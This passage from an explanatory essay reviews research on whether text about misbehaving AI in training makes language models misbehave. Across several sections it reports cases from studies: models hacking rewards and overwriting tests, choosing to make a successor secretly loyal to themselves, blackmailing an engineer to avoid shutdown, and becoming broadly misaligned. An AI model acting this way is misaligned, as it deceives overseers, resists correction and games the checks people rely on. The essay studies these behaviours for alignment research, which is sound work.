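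The documents therefore made hacking more likely, but they were mostly wrong about the models trained on them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one set made the largest model certain it would hack, the other made it certain it would not, and the chance of hacking rises linearly with the model's credence p. Then the chance of hacking is f(p) = 0.035 + 0.056p, and the only fixed point is about 0.037. If a model with this curve corrected its expectations by observing itself, it would soon expect to hack rarely.

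Hu and colleagues used a concentrated set of documents at the end of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead pretrained models from scratch on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

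The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The scenarios were in two groups, and the added documents described AIs in situations like those in the first group. The researchers wrote no documents for the second group.

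| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI (about 1% of the text) | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI (about 1% of the text) | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for Turner's worry, since removing ordinary text about AI made the models choose better. The third row is weaker evidence, because the added documents raised misaligned choices by six points in the first group and not at all in the second. A model that chose at random would score 50%. Each version was expensive to train, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. The models also only chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting.

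### How much survives later training

In Hu and colleagues' study, realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deception and overwriting tests, though small differences in milder behaviour sometimes remained. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* cites this result to argue that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator.

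Tice and colleagues found a more lasting effect. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained with added documents about misbehaving AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a prediction that AI will misbehave could be self-fulfilling before post-training but self-defeating afterwards.

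Their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports tests that did include it. The tests used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's "constitution", which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout.

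The most serious contrary evidence comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), in which models with up to 110 billion parameters chose ships for trading voyages. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

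When the motives later conflicted, the largest charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fits an earlier finding by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that documents about a model's intended values can change what it learns from identical later training. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had learned about the charter from 190 million tokens of documents.

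Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in a smaller model. With ordinary training on examples, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points, but with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8. Anthropic's result may differ because its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas the shipping rewards were consistent with either motive. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of the leading companies.

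### Character, self-belief or association

These experiments show that text about AI can change a model's behaviour. They do not show whether the model resembles the climber, whose belief about himself affects what he does. There are at least three ways to interpret the results.

On the *character* reading, the model continues a text as a character in it would act. The character need not resemble a computer. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. On the *self-belief* reading, the model's belief about what it will do guides its actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* suggests something close to this, that text could shape models' beliefs about how AIs are expected to behave. On the *association* reading, the text simply makes some words and actions more likely,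 as seeing many chess games makes chess moves more likely.

A thought experiment could help separate them. Suppose a model named Alpha is trained on documents that say Alpha cheats and another model, Beta, doesn't. Alpha then cheats on coding tests, and researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Character | Self-belief | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents say repeatedly that Alpha never cheats | Less cheating | Less cheating | No less cheating |
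| Alpha plays the part of Beta | Less cheating | Little change | Little change |
| Alpha keeps its usual role but sees convincing records showing that it hasn't cheated | Little change | Less cheating | Little change |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because the records could also count as a description of the character. Another test would be whether Alpha uses its forecast for anything else. A model that predicts it will be tempted might ask someone to check its work to keep the result honest, just as the bakery founder signed a lease because she doubted her own persistence.

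Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents used words related to hacking about equally often but mostly had opposite effects, which is evidence against explaining the results by word association alone. Association may still explain part of the results. The "never" documents made the largest model reason about reward more often (2.2% of the time, up from 0.5%), apparently because some of these documents discussed how to maximise it.

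Anthropic favours the character reading of the blackmail results. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports its explanation that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that Claude was slightly more likely to blackmail when the researchers called it "Alex". That fits the character reading, but it also fits a self-belief reading in which Claude expects Claude to behave well but has no such expectation of Alex.

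Euronews (2026) reports that the company has gone further and said that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. The company's experiments suggest that it came from pretraining, since a scaled-down version of the company's post-training reduced the behaviour only slightly. But pretraining text also contains many stories about people blackmailing each other, so the experiments don't show that stories about AI caused it.

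Cheating may also teach a model what kind of character it is playing. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Anthropic researchers found that models rewarded for hacking became broadly misaligned, and that adding one line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable reduced the misalignment. In a passage quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), they suggest that the models had learned from pretraining to associate hacking with misalignment.

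Training on documents is a less reliable way to break that link. The same researchers succeeded with pretraining-style documents, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), but Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that training on synthetic documents doesn't protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

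The shipping experiment is hard to reconcile with the self-belief reading. After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter-trained model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, but rarely followed it. Under reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the most profitable ship. If a belief does guide the model's actions, researchers can't discover it just by asking the model.

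### Language models as self-predictors

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay written under Richard Ngo's mentorship, develops the self-belief reading. It argues that a language model has no underlying reward to maximise, and that its outputs are predictions of whatever would make the most coherent world. The essay treats both actions and goals as beliefs, as Ngo's belief webs do. In the essay, a goal is a belief that the agent considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated".

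The essay's main example is a Google DeepMind study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that an ethical test was artificial and behaved badly anyway. Gemini tended to behave well if it thought the test was a trap, and worse if it thought it was a puzzle or simulation. A model with a fixed desire to survive or to look good shouldn't change its behaviour so easily, but a model that predicts how a story continues might, because blackmail seems a likely next step in a story about an AI that faces deletion and finds blackmail material.

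This explanation is hard to test, because researchers could call any response the most coherent one after seeing it. To avoid that, they could ask other people, or the model itself, to rate in advance how well each response would fit each scenario. They could then check whether these ratings predict the model's behaviour better than its apparent interests do.

A second objection is that, in one sense, every language model acts as it predicts. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the standard way to generate text is to pick a word at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, it will answer "yes" 70% of the time. It is like the robot with the copying motor, for which every credence is accurate. This kind of self-prediction can't explain why a model blackmails in 19% of cases instead of 65%, because the prediction would be accurate at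 either rate. The explanation must lie in the text and rewards that set the probabilities.

The comparison suggests why training text might matter. Like the robot with the copying motor, a model trained only to predict its own random outputs would not change systematically. It would keep the tendencies it had acquired until new text or rewards changed them. Nothing would then restore the old ones, which fits how easily a few examples overrode the charter.

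The essay's stronger claim concerns beliefs about whole actions, such as "I will report this fraud". To support it, researchers would have to show that changing such a belief changes what the model does. The essay cites an experiment in which changing the description of an AI's identity in its prompt affected harmful behaviour about as much as changing its goal did. But a new description could change the character the model plays without changing what it believes about itself. The essay also says it lacks a full mathematical model, and that its definition of a goal doesn't yet cover ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

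### Loops within a model and across generations

During pretraining, a model's predictions can't affect the text it is predicting, because people have already written it. A loop within one model requires its outputs to affect what it does next, which can happen in a single conversation. One of Turner's readers suggests that after one misaligned action, a model may keep acting misaligned because it is now playing the part of a misaligned AI.

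Reinforcement learning creates a longer loop, because the model trains on its own answers and can be rewarded only for things it tries. Hu and colleagues think this is why the effects of their documents lasted better after reinforcement learning than after training on other people's examples. In another experiment, they trained models until the models rarely reasoned about reward, then rewarded them for hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

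When a model misbehaves, people write about it, and a later model learns from what they wrote. The Anthropic researchers quoted by mbgsec saw signs that earlier papers on misaligned models had influenced their own models' behaviour. A model can also be trained directly on another model's text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on that model's descriptions of itself, it became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate. Descriptions from the original model didn't have a similar effect. But models can pick up traits from each other's text even when the content seems unrelated to those traits, so the misalignment may not have come from a change in what the model believed about itself.

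A rough calculation shows how the public loop could develop. Let p be the share of AI behaviour in a model's training text that is misaligned. Suppose the model misbehaves at a rate of f(p) = 0.09 + 0.42p, which is a straight line between Tice and colleagues' results for the two sets of added documents. (Those models also saw ordinary text about AI, and this ignores post-training, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

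If people describe a model's good and bad behaviour in proportion to how often each occurs, the misbehaviour rate has one attracting fixed point, at about 0.16. Starting from a rate of 0.45, successive models misbehave at rates of 0.28, 0.21 and 0.18. But people tend to write about AI when it does something alarming. If they are ten times as likely to describe a case of misbehaviour as a case of good behaviour, the fixed point rises to about 0.47. Starting from 0.16, the rate then climbs to 0.37 in the next model and 0.45 in the one after.

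This loop has the same structure as the bank-run forecast. It could occur under any of the three readings, because it requires only that text about misbehaviour makes misbehaviour more likely. The loop within a model resembles the robot's case only if the self-belief reading is right.

### Changing the text

Developers could filter out text about misaligned AI or add text about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, yet adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and about as well as doing both. They suggest that the filtered model had hardly seen an AI face a high-stakes decision, while many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful option and rejected it. Another drawback of filtering, raised by one of Turner's readers, is that a model meant to help make later AI systems safe needs to know how they can go wrong.

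Adding good examples also takes fairly little training. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

However, developers most want such documents to work in situations they can't demonstrate in advance. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. The documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

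A more controversial remedy is for people to publish less about how AI might go wrong. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites Hu and colleagues' study as a reason for caution. Turner disagrees, and added a note to his post telling readers to change AI training instead of human conversations. AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about the future of AI, calls its writing "a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues' experiment supports this. They added about 5.5 billion tokens on misbehaving AI, equivalent to more than a million essays of 5,000 tokens each, and raised misaligned choices by at most six points before post-training.

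Some texts may influence a model more than their length suggests. An expert consulted by AI Futures Project was more concerned about research papers that describe the misbehaviour of a particular named model, because a later model may identify with it. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Evan Hubinger, who worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, has raised the related concern that the problem may become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the text about those is far more negative.
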